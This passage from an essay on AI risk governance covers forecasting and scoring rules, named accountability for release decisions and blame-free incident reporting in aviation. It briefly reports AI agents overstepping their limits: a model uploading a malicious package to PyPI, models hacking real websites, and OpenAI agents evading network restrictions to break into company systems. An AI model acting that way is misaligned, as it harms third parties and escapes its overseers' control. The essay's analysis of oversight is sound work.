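
Even a proper scoring rule only works if the forecaster cares most about the score. If the company gives a prize to the single most accurate person, an extreme guess may be the best way to win it. An executive whose bonus for a launch is worth more to them than a good score will accept a bad one.

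### Seven objections and their replies

Tetlock and Mellers collect seven objections from people who think accuracy is too hard to measure. They reply in general terms in the chapter, and the companion article gives some of the detail.

Two of the objections are about luck. An unforeseeable shock can make a sound analysis look wrong or a far-fetched theory look right. Averaging over many forecasts reduces this problem because good and bad luck roughly cancel. It works less well when a single surprise affects all the forecasts at once. Twenty predictions about the same AI model may succeed or fail together, in which case they provide much less evidence of skill than 20 independent predictions would.

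Another objection is that deadlines are arbitrary. In 1988, an expert might have expected the Soviet Union to break up within ten years but not within five. It broke up in 1991, so the expert was wrong about the five-year deadline but closer to the truth than most colleagues. Asking for the probability that an event will happen by each of several dates mostly solves this, because the expert then gets some credit for taking the possibility seriously.

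Three objections to scoring forecasters on accuracy arise because people act on forecasts. A warning can turn out wrong because officials heed it and prevent the harm, as some believe happened with the Y2K computer bug. A forecast can also cause what it predicts. For example, an army that expects a neutral population to support the Taliban may treat people so harshly that they do. And a forecast may assume a policy that nobody adopts, so there is no outcome to compare it with.

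The best reply to all three is to ask for a separate probability under each option. An analyst might put the chance of serious misuse within six months at 12% if the company releases a model with its present filters, and at 3% if it adds monitoring. The company then scores only the forecast for the option it chose. This handles self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts fairly well, as long as the options include the response to the warning. But forecasts for rejected options go untested, so an analyst who exaggerates the danger of a release and gets the model held is never scored on that forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts conditional forecasts first among the unsolved problems for AI forecasting systems.

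The seventh objection is that some errors are the right mistake to make. An analyst who overstated a danger may argue that missing it would have been far worse than a false alarm. The threshold for acting should account for that difference separately from the estimate. The 10% threshold in the earlier example already allows for harm being nine times as bad as delay. An analyst who believes the risk is 5% but reports 15% counts that difference twice and takes the decision away from the people who set the threshold.

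Tetlock and Mellers also suggest that analysts could offer their overseers a choice of scores that give extra weight to one kind of error. Such scores are hard to design. If a company simply multiplied the Brier score by nine whenever harm occurred, an analyst who believed the risk was 10% would get the best expected score by reporting 50%. It seems safer to score the probabilities with an ordinary proper scoring rule and argue about values when setting the threshold.

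### Questions with answers within months

Catastrophes are too rare to provide a series of cases to average, so the scores have to come from smaller, more frequent events. Forecasters test the wording of a question by checking whether a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means. "Will our safeguards hold?" is too vague to pass, but it could be rewritten as "Will the outside testers, given 500 hours, find by March 31 one method that gets at least half of these 100 dangerous requests past the filter?" The number of hours has to be fixed because a company could otherwise get the answer it wanted by hiring fewer testers.

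A fixed score on a fixed test is a better subject for forecasts than whether the next model will cross a danger threshold, which is also a good subject, because companies write their own thresholds and sometimes rewrite them. In August 2026, Anthropic reported results from a test of how well its models could stand in for its own researchers. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased model, Model 2, scored 62.8% (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Staff could forecast whether any model the company finishes by next June will score above 75% on the same version of the test. An independent measure would be better still, such as the benchmark from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which measures how long a task a model can complete. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for near-term forecasts of this benchmark in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI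 Timelines*.

Incidents also make good forecasting questions. Anthropic has described how Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. A forecaster could estimate the chance that the company will report another attack on a real system by a certain date. But an incident can affect a forecaster's score only after someone discovers it. Mowshowitz notes that in one of Anthropic's tests, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that the company found out only from a later review. Until that review, anyone who had forecast no such incidents would have looked accurate.

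Public registers of incidents can help settle such questions, but they need careful reading. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry headed *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), so a question that counted every entry would count the publication of a risk report alongside real accidents.

People who are scored should not choose the questions or judge the answers. Tetlock and Mellers warn that managers could inflate their scores by adding easy questions or by reclassifying errors as "almost right" or "just off on timing". A forecaster who says every day that it won't rain in Phoenix in summer will have a very good Brier score. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with that of a simple rule, such as always predicting no change, on the same questions. People who are scored individually can also be tempted to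 withhold information from colleagues, which team scores would discourage.

### The forecasters' record so far

The longest record on AI comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier contests. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and both groups had badly underestimated AI.

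| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Underestimating progress is the dangerous error for a safety decision, because a company that expects slow progress will have its safeguards ready too late. The Olympiad question also shows how much the choice of score matters. Forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% get Brier scores of 1.91 and 1.67, which are both terrible and close together. Their logarithmic scores are further apart, at 3.77 and 2.45.

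Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, so a company would do better to collect several independent estimates than to rely on its best forecaster. The institute also found no link between accuracy on these questions and views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A good score on short-term questions is therefore little reason to trust someone's view of human extinction, though it is a reason to trust their next short-term forecast.

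The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth round, in which the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The survey closed on June 10, 2026. Two days later, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Both were already on the market, so the order didn't count as restricting a first release. That is frustrating for anyone who had expected something like it, but a scorer who makes one exception to a question's wording will have to make others.

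The panel also shows why "if" questions can be slow to settle. The median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI will publish the figure long before anyone knows which forecast to score. MIT FutureTech's forecasts will also take time to score. Its experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 24 AI risks over 2025–2030, and someone will first have to decide what level of harm occurred.

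Good forecasts have become cheap. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems. The AI team was 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Alexander recalls that a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A director who doubts a company's estimate can now get a second opinion in an afternoon. That opinion won't draw on the company's confidential test results, but if the staff's estimate is 2% and several outside systems give 20%, the director has a good reason to ask what the staff know.

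AI companies are well behind the panels. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports are probably the closest thing to a series of forecasts that any of them publishes, but they rate the main risks in words. The first, from February 2026, rated the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research as "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. Later events can't settle the disagreement, because nobody has said what would show that "very low" was wrong.

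In August, Anthropic raised a different rating, for the risk that its models act against their makers' intentions in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low", Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz says the individual claims in the company's report still pointed to "very low", and that it chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. He thinks "low" was the right grade. But readers can't tell how much of the change reflects a higher estimate of the risk and how much is a margin for safety. The same confusion underlies the defence of having made the right mistake.

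Anthropic could fix this with few changes. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) already divides the argument about sabotage into numbered claims, and staff could attach a few forecasts about the coming months to each one. With 20 forecasts per report and a new report every three to six months, the company would have 80 to 160 forecasts after two years, enough to show whether its "very low" tends to mean one in a thousand or one in 20.

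## The case for naming one responsible person

An accurate forecast does no good if nobody has to act on it. Every member of a release committee may see that the risk is 20%, assume that somebody else will object, and point out afterwards that the committee made the decision. People who favour a single decision-maker see this as the main weakness in how companies handle risk. They would give one named person the authority to make each important decision, and penalise that person for neglecting it.

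### How committees dilute responsibility

The best-known evidence that people do less when others share the responsibility is a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané. Students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently have a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else was listening, 85% reported the seizure before it ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could also hear it. The effect may be weaker in a release committee, because its members have more time and can talk to one another.

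Committees also weaken each decider's incentive to avoid harm. Suppose a launch brings each decider a bonus worth 1, and harm brings a total penalty of 10, which the deciders share equally. Someone deciding alone gains from releasing a model only if the chance of harm is below 1 ÷ 10, or 10%, which is the right threshold in the earlier example. On a committee of eight, each member's share of the penalty is 1.25, so each gains from a release if the chance of harm is below 80%.

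Naming one person could make decisions too cautious. By the same arithmetic, a penalty of 80 would give the committee the right threshold, but would lead a lone decider to hold any model with more than a 1.25% chance of harm. A company that moves from a committee to a single owner may therefore need to reduce the penalty.

It doesn't have to abolish the committee, though, since a single owner can still collect eight estimates before deciding alone.

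### An owner, a date, a number and a tested stop

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) makes the most detailed recent proposal for AI. Every AI company would state publicly who inside it can stop a model and who answers for letting it go ahead. Under the proposal, the statement must name a person rather than a committee or job title, give the date the arrangement took effect, and include a number that outsiders can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. Someone must also have used the power to stop a model, or tested it in front of independent observers. A company that has never tested this power should say so.

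The owner would have to complete a decision record before acting. The record would also name the people who supplied the evidence and raised objections, and state whether anyone can still stop or undo the decision. Staff would later add what happened. An independent supervisor, proposed separately, would read the full record. The public would get a summary that names the owner, so if the owner overrode a warning, everyone could see who did it. The summary would leave out the objectors' names so that a junior employee could object safely.

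A serious accident, or credible signs that the process had failed, would trigger a public review. The reviewers would ask whether the owner disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and left the critic alone. Under this form of process accountability, a named owner who did all of this would have a good defence even if the model did great harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues fear that judging owners by outcomes would lead them to act like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients.

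Advocates of naming one responsible person would also record who chose the tests and who classed an incident as minor, because release is only the last of a long series of decisions. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got round network restrictions and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its significance until an audit in July. A named owner would have had to decide in May whether the traffic was minor, and might have asked more questions. But the owner might also have sincerely signed it off as minor, because people can sign off an incident without understanding it.

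Agents that keep carrying out a standing instruction would also need owners. Each agent would have a written purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. In one survey for a company that sells control tools, 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, though Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves treat the survey as rough.

The proposal's main practical attraction is that a company could publish the names, dates and numbers next week, without slowing down or waiting for its rivals. The evidence for it is limited. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it with fifty older arrangements, from football referees to flight recorders. These show that the idea is familiar, but not that it would work at an AI company. Three of the four researchers disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

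### Britain's rules for bankers

British banks have worked under a similar arrangement, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, since March 2016. It grew out of the 2008 financial crisis, after which a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) quotes the commission's conclusion that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, runs the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how firms behave towards customers and markets.

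Every senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the firm combines these statements into a map. Some duties, such as overseeing the firm's arrangements for whistleblowers, must be assigned to someone on the map. Senior managers need a regulator's approval before they start. One level down, the firm itself certifies each year that staff who could do serious damage are fit for their jobs. A firm hiring for any of these posts must get references covering the previous six years, which makes it harder for people to hide a bad record from a new employer. Older rules on pay let banks withhold deferred bonuses and sometimes reclaim bonuses already paid.

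The regulator can penalise the manager in charge only if it shows that the bank broke a rule in the manager's area and that the manager did not take the steps someone in that post could reasonably have taken to prevent it. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they took such steps, but dropped the plan before it took effect. A separate criminal offence, with a maximum of seven years in prison, covers senior managers who knowingly take a risk that brings down their bank, if their conduct fell far below what was reasonable. Nobody seems to have been charged with this offence.

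The case most like an AI release involved TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. Over a weekend in April 2018, it moved its services to a new computer platform built by SABIS, part of the same group. The data transferred successfully, but online, telephone and branch banking failed, and some problems lasted for months. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had relied too heavily on a letter from SABIS. About two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote that some tests were unfinished but it was confident the platform would be ready. It cited assurances from its own suppliers, some of which had caveats. In one paragraph of a memo recommending the move, Abarca wrote that TSB could rely on the letter. He hadn't checked whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' assurances critically, and nobody put the letter in the board's papers.

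The PRA found this "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his post and fined him £81,620, after a discount for settling. An executive at an AI company could fail in the same way by passing on a contractor's assurance that the filters work. The PRA judged Abarca on what he did with the information he had, and it acknowledged that he had helped to postpone the move once before. But it investigated him because the move had gone wrong, and it would probably never have contacted an equally trusting officer whose move went smoothly. Macfarlanes, a law firm, noted that the findings concerned Abarca's own assurances, which left open whether a manager could be liable for failings by subordinates.

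Penalties like his are rare. The FCA has given figures for its investigations of senior managers in two replies to freedom-of-information requests, *Reference Case Number* FOI8715 and *Reference Case Number* FOI11771.

| FCA investigations of senior managers | March 2016 to March 2022 | January 2022 to October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 71 | 24 |
| Closed | 24 | 32 |
| Closed without formal action | 20 | 28 |
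| Fine or public censure | 2 | 2 |
| Ban | 1 | 0 |

The two periods overlap by about three months, and some of the cases without formal action led to a quieter supervisory response. Even so, HSF Kramer (2024), another law firm, calculated that 93% of the recent cases had ended without action, while the FCA's chief executive wanted only a third to end that way. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* reports the best-known penalty, a £642,430 fine on Barclays chief executive Jes Staley in 2018. He was fined for trying to identify a whistleblower, so we can learn little from his case about how regulators would treat an honest misjudgment of risk.

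A penalty that regulators seldom use can still change behaviour. In the PRA's evaluation, 94% of the senior managers who responded thought the regime had changed behaviour for the better. But few managers would want to tell their regulator otherwise, and the PRA advised caution. Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than a tenth of the 1,500 financial institutions involved. The Banking Standards Board, which is independent of the regulator, asks bank employees whether their leaders take responsibility, especially when things go wrong. Agreement rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This increase is encouraging but modest, and there was no comparison group.

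The regime may have been most useful in everyday supervision. About 70% of PRA supervisors said it had helped them hold individuals to account, and in letters to banks they increasingly ask which senior manager will deal with a particular risk. Banks have been less keen to report their own people. In about four and a half years, they notified the PRA of only 16 cases in which they had disciplined a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, across roughly 7,850 senior posts. The PRA also could not show that the regime had made pay cuts larger or more frequent.

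After ten years of the Senior Managers & Certification Regime, the UK government thinks much of the paperwork is unnecessary but still wants a named person at the top. In 2025 the government and the regulators set out to halve the regime's administrative burden. The government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) would remove the legal requirement for annual certification, which several firms called a formality, and the detailed law on statements of responsibilities, although regulators could still demand both under their own rules. For some senior posts, firms could notify the regulator of an appointment rather than wait for approval. Senior managers would keep their personal duty to take reasonable steps. The bill was in the House of Lords in July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

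Simmons & Simmons also describe the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance from the same month. None of its respondents wanted to give up the regime's model of accountability. But the review warned that managers will find it hard to show that they took reasonable steps to control an AI system that is opaque and acts largely on its own. Executives at AI companies would have the same difficulty, probably to a greater degree.

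### Signing the accounts

The United States took a narrower approach after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to sign a certificate with each quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have reviewed the report, that as far as they know it contains no material falsehood and presents the company's finances fairly, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls and told the auditors about serious weaknesses. The maximum penalty for knowingly signing a false certificate is a $1 million fine and 10 years in prison, rising to $5 million and 20 years if the violation is wilful.

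Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the act. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge fraud, but Scrushy maintained that they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. It is hard to prove what an executive knew, and an executive who asks few questions knows less. The British test handles this better because failing to ask can itself be the offence.

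Sarbanes-Oxley also has a penalty that doesn't depend on what the executives knew. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the two executives may have to repay their bonuses and their profits from selling shares in the year after the false report, even if someone else was responsible.

An AI company could easily write a similar certificate for its risk reports. The chief executive might certify that the report omits no serious objection they know of. Many executives who sign accounts first collect signed assurances from their subordinates, and an AI executive would probably do the same. This makes more people check their own work, but it also gives the executive a defence if the report proves wrong. A bigger difficulty is that accountants have detailed standards for what makes accounts fair, but nobody has equivalent standards for finding that the risk of catastrophe is "very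 low".

### AI law and the suits against Altman

AI law mostly penalises companies. Under the European Union's AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it can't fine the person who approved the release. Companies that sign the code of practice agree to allocate responsibility for serious risks among their managers, but they don't have to publish who made each decision. California's SB 53 also penalises the developer. Even if a law penalised individuals, it would be hard at present to show that an executive had broken a commitment. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" about steps as important as pausing development.

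Under general American law, courts can hold executives liable for a company's wrongs if they personally took part, but not merely because they run the company. Plaintiffs suing over ChatGPT therefore make detailed allegations about Sam Altman's own conduct. In a complaint published by the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), Jacob Irwin, who blames the chatbot for a psychological breakdown, alleges that Altman knowingly sped up the 2024 launch of the model GPT-4o and bypassed safety protocols. The Tech Justice Law Project's June 2026 complaint, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), alleges that he personally overruled his safety team and squeezed months of testing into a week. Irwin's case has joined a group of similar ones before a San Francisco court.

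Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. The ten-count suit seeks to hold Altman personally liable (Tech Times, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front on AI Safety*, 2026). In late September, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court to bar the company and Altman from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). Uthmeier had earlier widened an investigation of OpenAI to include possible criminal charges (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026).

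No court seems to have held an AI executive personally liable for releasing a model. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit against OpenAI and Altman by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The judge rejected an argument about a parallel state court case and did not decide whether Altman was to blame. The founders of the chatbot company Character.AI were also defendants in a suit over a teenager's death, which was settled.

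A decision record would make such cases easier to decide, because the lawyers could request a document showing who overruled whom. Company lawyers know this, so some would presumably advise executives to write down as little as possible. A voluntary record may therefore contain the least information about the most important decisions.

### Who ends up taking the blame

A company could name someone with little power and blame that person when things go wrong. Critics might say this happened to Abarca, apparently the only individual whom regulators fined over TSB's move. But the PRA also fined the bank £18.9 million, so his penalty didn't shield his employer. Rosenbacke and colleagues try to prevent scapegoating by requiring a senior owner and recording everyone else's part in the decision. The owner must also be able to refuse a launch that the chief executive wants. Few people can refuse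 their own boss, so at most AI companies the owner of a major release should probably be the chief executive.

Some failures happen only because separate mistakes combine, as when one team writes weak tests and another misreads an alert. Blaming the owner for the whole accident would be unfair, and investigators who have found a culprit may stop looking for other causes. Supporters of naming one person reply that the owner answers only for his or her own part. The PRA fined Abarca, who did not write the faulty code, for accepting an assurance he should have questioned. The distinction is sound, though an angry public may ignore it after a catastrophe.

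Companies can also reduce the effect of a penalty by covering it for the executive. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets them reimburse executives who acted in good faith, and insurance often covers legal costs and settlements. But the FCA forbids firms to pay their employees' fines or insure against them, and an American appeals court ruled in 2010 that a company could not protect its executives from having to repay money under Sarbanes-Oxley. Even so, a fine of £81,620 would mean little to someone whose shares in an AI company are worth many millions. Holding back part of those shares for several years, as British banks do with bonuses, would matter more.

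The people best able to judge the risks may also refuse the job. The PRA found that bankers' early nervousness had faded, but it heard concerns that firms would choose safe candidates who resembled their existing managers. Some firms were also nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment in a reference. Firms were clearly still finding candidates, because they made 1,360 applications for approval of senior managers in the year to September 2020. But the PRA surveyed managers who had accepted the job, so its survey could not show how many good candidates had turned it down.

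AI companies have fewer candidates to choose from, and someone who understands the dangers of the newest models can earn a great deal as a researcher without signing off on any decisions. Higher pay would help companies fill the role, as would a written promise, made before any accident, to defend the responsible person if their decision record shows reasonable care.

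## The case for protecting decision-makers from blame

A company that promises to defend a careful decision-maker after an accident already shields that person from some blame. Many safety specialists would go further because, they argue, people who expect punishment hide their mistakes, and an institution can't prevent large mistakes if it never hears about small ones.

In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson compared drug errors in eight hospital nursing units. She expected the best-run units to have the fewest, but they had more. Her explanation was that nurses in those units were less afraid to talk about errors, so more came to light. The sample was tiny, but the result should worry a board that is reassured by a low number of reported incidents.

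### Error, habit and recklessness

People in aviation call this approach "just culture". In the version popularized by David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer, managers respond differently to errors, risky habits and recklessness.

An error is a slip or misjudgment that a trained and careful person could make. An engineer might mistype a network rule and leave a test environment open to the internet. Managers should reassure the engineer and change the system so that one typing mistake can't do so much damage. A risky habit is a shortcut whose danger people have stopped noticing, as when a team closes alerts unread because nearly all of them have been false. Managers should coach the team and reduce the number of false alerts. Recklessness deserves punishment because it means consciously taking a serious risk without good reason, such as by switching off the monitoring to finish a training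 run on time.

Habits cause the most trouble because everyone nearby shares them. In *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation for the Danish aviation authority, Christensen (2007) warned that deviations can become normal, citing the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an example. The psychologist James Reason suggested asking whether other people with the same training would have done the same thing. If so, punishing one of them will change little. But everyone in an industry can pass this test while doing something dangerous.

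European aviation law protects front-line staff whose actions fit their training and experience, but does not cover gross negligence or deliberate violations. Organisations still need motivation and skill to put the principle into practice, according to the white paper *The Future of Safety Culture in European Air Traffic Management*.

The principle is harder to apply to executives, because releasing an AI model is always deliberate. An executive who looked carefully and put the risk at 3%, when it was really 30%, made an error, while one who knew it was 30% and went ahead was arguably reckless. The two releases look the same from outside, so this kind of protection depends on a record of what the executive believed at the time.

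### How American pilots report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a hill on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the following year. It soon decided that pilots would be more open with someone else, because the FAA can suspend their licences. NASA therefore runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, under rules in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

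A pilot who descends below the assigned altitude without causing an accident can report it to NASA. The report includes a strip with the pilot's name and contact details. NASA staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they pass it to the authorities with the name attached. Otherwise, they can contact the pilot with questions. They then time-stamp the strip, return it without keeping a copy, and delete anything else that could identify the people involved. NASA publishes what it learns, and the FAA can correct a confusing chart or procedure.

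The FAA may hear about the descent anyway, perhaps from a controller. It can't use the NASA report, or information derived from it, as evidence for a penalty, but it can pursue the case with other evidence and formally find that the pilot broke the rules. The returned strip then becomes valuable. The FAA will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if all of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
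- it involved no crime or accident and revealed no lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she should have noticed it.

The FAA says NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality. The waiver distorts the sample, because pilots have most reason to report an incident when they suspect the FAA already knows about it. The reports are therefore more useful for identifying hazards than for estimating how common they are.

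### What happened in Denmark

Denmark's experience shows how much confidentiality matters to reporting. In 1997, the freedom of information act required its aviation authority to reveal the contents of pilots' reports. In 1998, according to Christensen, the authority received half as many reports as in 1996.

Denmark's parliament voted unanimously in 2001 to make reporting of flight safety problems compulsory, while barring the aviation authority from disclosing a report or prosecuting someone on the basis of it. Anyone who breaks the confidentiality commits an offence, as *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* notes. According to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), which gives figures for the first two years, reports of problems in flight rose by more than 75%. About 24% of the 3,617 reports the authority received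 in 2002 concerned air traffic control problems of a type that nobody had previously reported to it.

If the number of reports had stayed at its 1998 level until the new law, a 75% increase would still have left it about an eighth below the 1996 level. Denmark also made reporting compulsory when it protected the people reporting, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the increase. The fall in 1998 is better evidence that exposure discourages people from reporting, because the authority had lost its confidentiality while the duty to report stayed the same.

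More reports are only useful if somebody acts on them. Many of the early Danish reports described aircraft straying, or nearly straying, onto runways, and in autumn 2002 the authority began a campaign against this. Among private pilots, the number of cases rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. These counts come from the reports themselves, so pilots might have stopped reporting, but that seems unlikely because the authority was still receiving about 3,700 reports of all kinds a year.

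### When accountability rewards the wrong decision

Fear of blame can also distort the decision itself. Gersen and Stephenson (2014) argue in *Over-Accountability* that officials sometimes serve the public worse because the public can remove them. This can happen even when nobody is foolish or corrupt. The public knows less than the official about which policy is best and is unsure how able or faithful the official is. An official who wants to stay in office therefore has a reason to do what people expect of a good official, even when something else would be better.

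Their example is a transport secretary, answerable to the President, who must decide whether to require rear-facing cameras in all new cars. The cameras are as likely to be worth their cost as not. To illustrate the trap with invented numbers, suppose that the secretary knows whether they are worth it and the President doesn't. Suppose also that the President thinks one secretary in three is secretly a friend of the car industry and would never choose to regulate it.

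A faithful secretary who decided on the merits would require cameras half the time. A decision against cameras is therefore as likely to come from a faithful secretary (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3) as from a friend of the industry (also 1/3), so it lowers the chance that the secretary is faithful from 67% to 50%. A replacement would have a 67% chance of being faithful, so a rational President dismisses a secretary who may have been right. Faithful secretaries who expect this require cameras every time, and the industry's friends copy them to keep their jobs.

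Gersen and Stephenson call this pandering. An AI regulator that newspapers suspect of being close to the companies could do the same, holding back a safe model to prove its independence.

The opposite temptation is posturing, which means taking a bold, risky action to seem competent when the ordinary choice would probably be better. It can work because competent people more often know something that justifies an unusual choice. An executive without such knowledge can imitate them by rushing out an ambitious model or by making a show of cancelling one. Officials may also stick to a policy after new evidence shows it is probably wrong. They may treat an unpopular group more harshly, or a sympathetic one more generously, than the public would want if it knew the facts.

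### The price of insulation

One remedy is to make officials less accountable for certain decisions. Legislators can hand those decisions to a court or an independent agency, change how long officials serve, or let them deliberate in private. Officials can still be held accountable for their other decisions. But this insulation also protects officials who favor the industry, because they no longer have to act like those who don't.

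The camera example shows when the loss is too great. The table gives the average loss per decision, counting a needless camera rule as a loss of 1.

| | Missing a useful rule costs 1 | Missing a useful rule costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable secretaries, who always require cameras | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Insulated secretaries, one in three of whom never requires them | 0.17 | 1.5 |

Insulation is better when the two errors are equally bad, but accountability is better, despite the pandering, when missing a useful rule is nine times as bad as the other error. The earlier example about releasing models used the same ratio for harm and delay. At that ratio, insulation would be worthwhile only if fewer than one secretary in nine were a friend of the industry.

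However, that result assumes the rule is useful half the time. If only one AI model in ten were unsafe, a regulator that held every model would cause so much needless delay that insulation would be better unless every official favored the industry. The argument for shielding an AI regulator therefore depends on how often models are dangerous and how many officials the companies have won over, both of which are disputed.

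Gersen and Stephenson's other remedy keeps the official accountable and adds an overseer who can correct the worst decisions. They warn that this can backfire. Stephenson and the political scientist Justin Fox showed in 2011 that a leader who expects a court to strike down a rash policy may posture more, because the court will spare the leader the consequences.

### What California and New York protect

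The two main American state laws on advanced AI protect some whistleblowers and some company filings, but neither contains anything like the pilots' waiver.

California's SB 53 bars large AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger. California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Officers and directors receive quarterly summaries of what employees disclose, except when the allegations concern them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Employees who suffer retaliation can sue for damages.

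SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers mainly staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed it. California's general law partly fills the gap because it already protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this includes breaches of SB 53. But a researcher outside the risk team who sees a danger that breaks no rule has much less protection.

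Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and less if lives are in immediate danger. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request. But according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the Office or the attorney general may share them with the governor, legislators, the federal government and other state agencies. The attorney general also enforces the law, so California has not separated the people who receive reports from the people who impose penalties, as American aviation deliberately did.

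SB 53's reporting threshold is also high. The state said the law did not require OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI did tell the public and European regulators, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026). The aviation industry learns most from events in which nobody was hurt, the kind SB 53 is most likely to miss.

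New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Legislators dropped the whistleblower protections from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules under the act and that the attorney general created a unit in November to enforce it.

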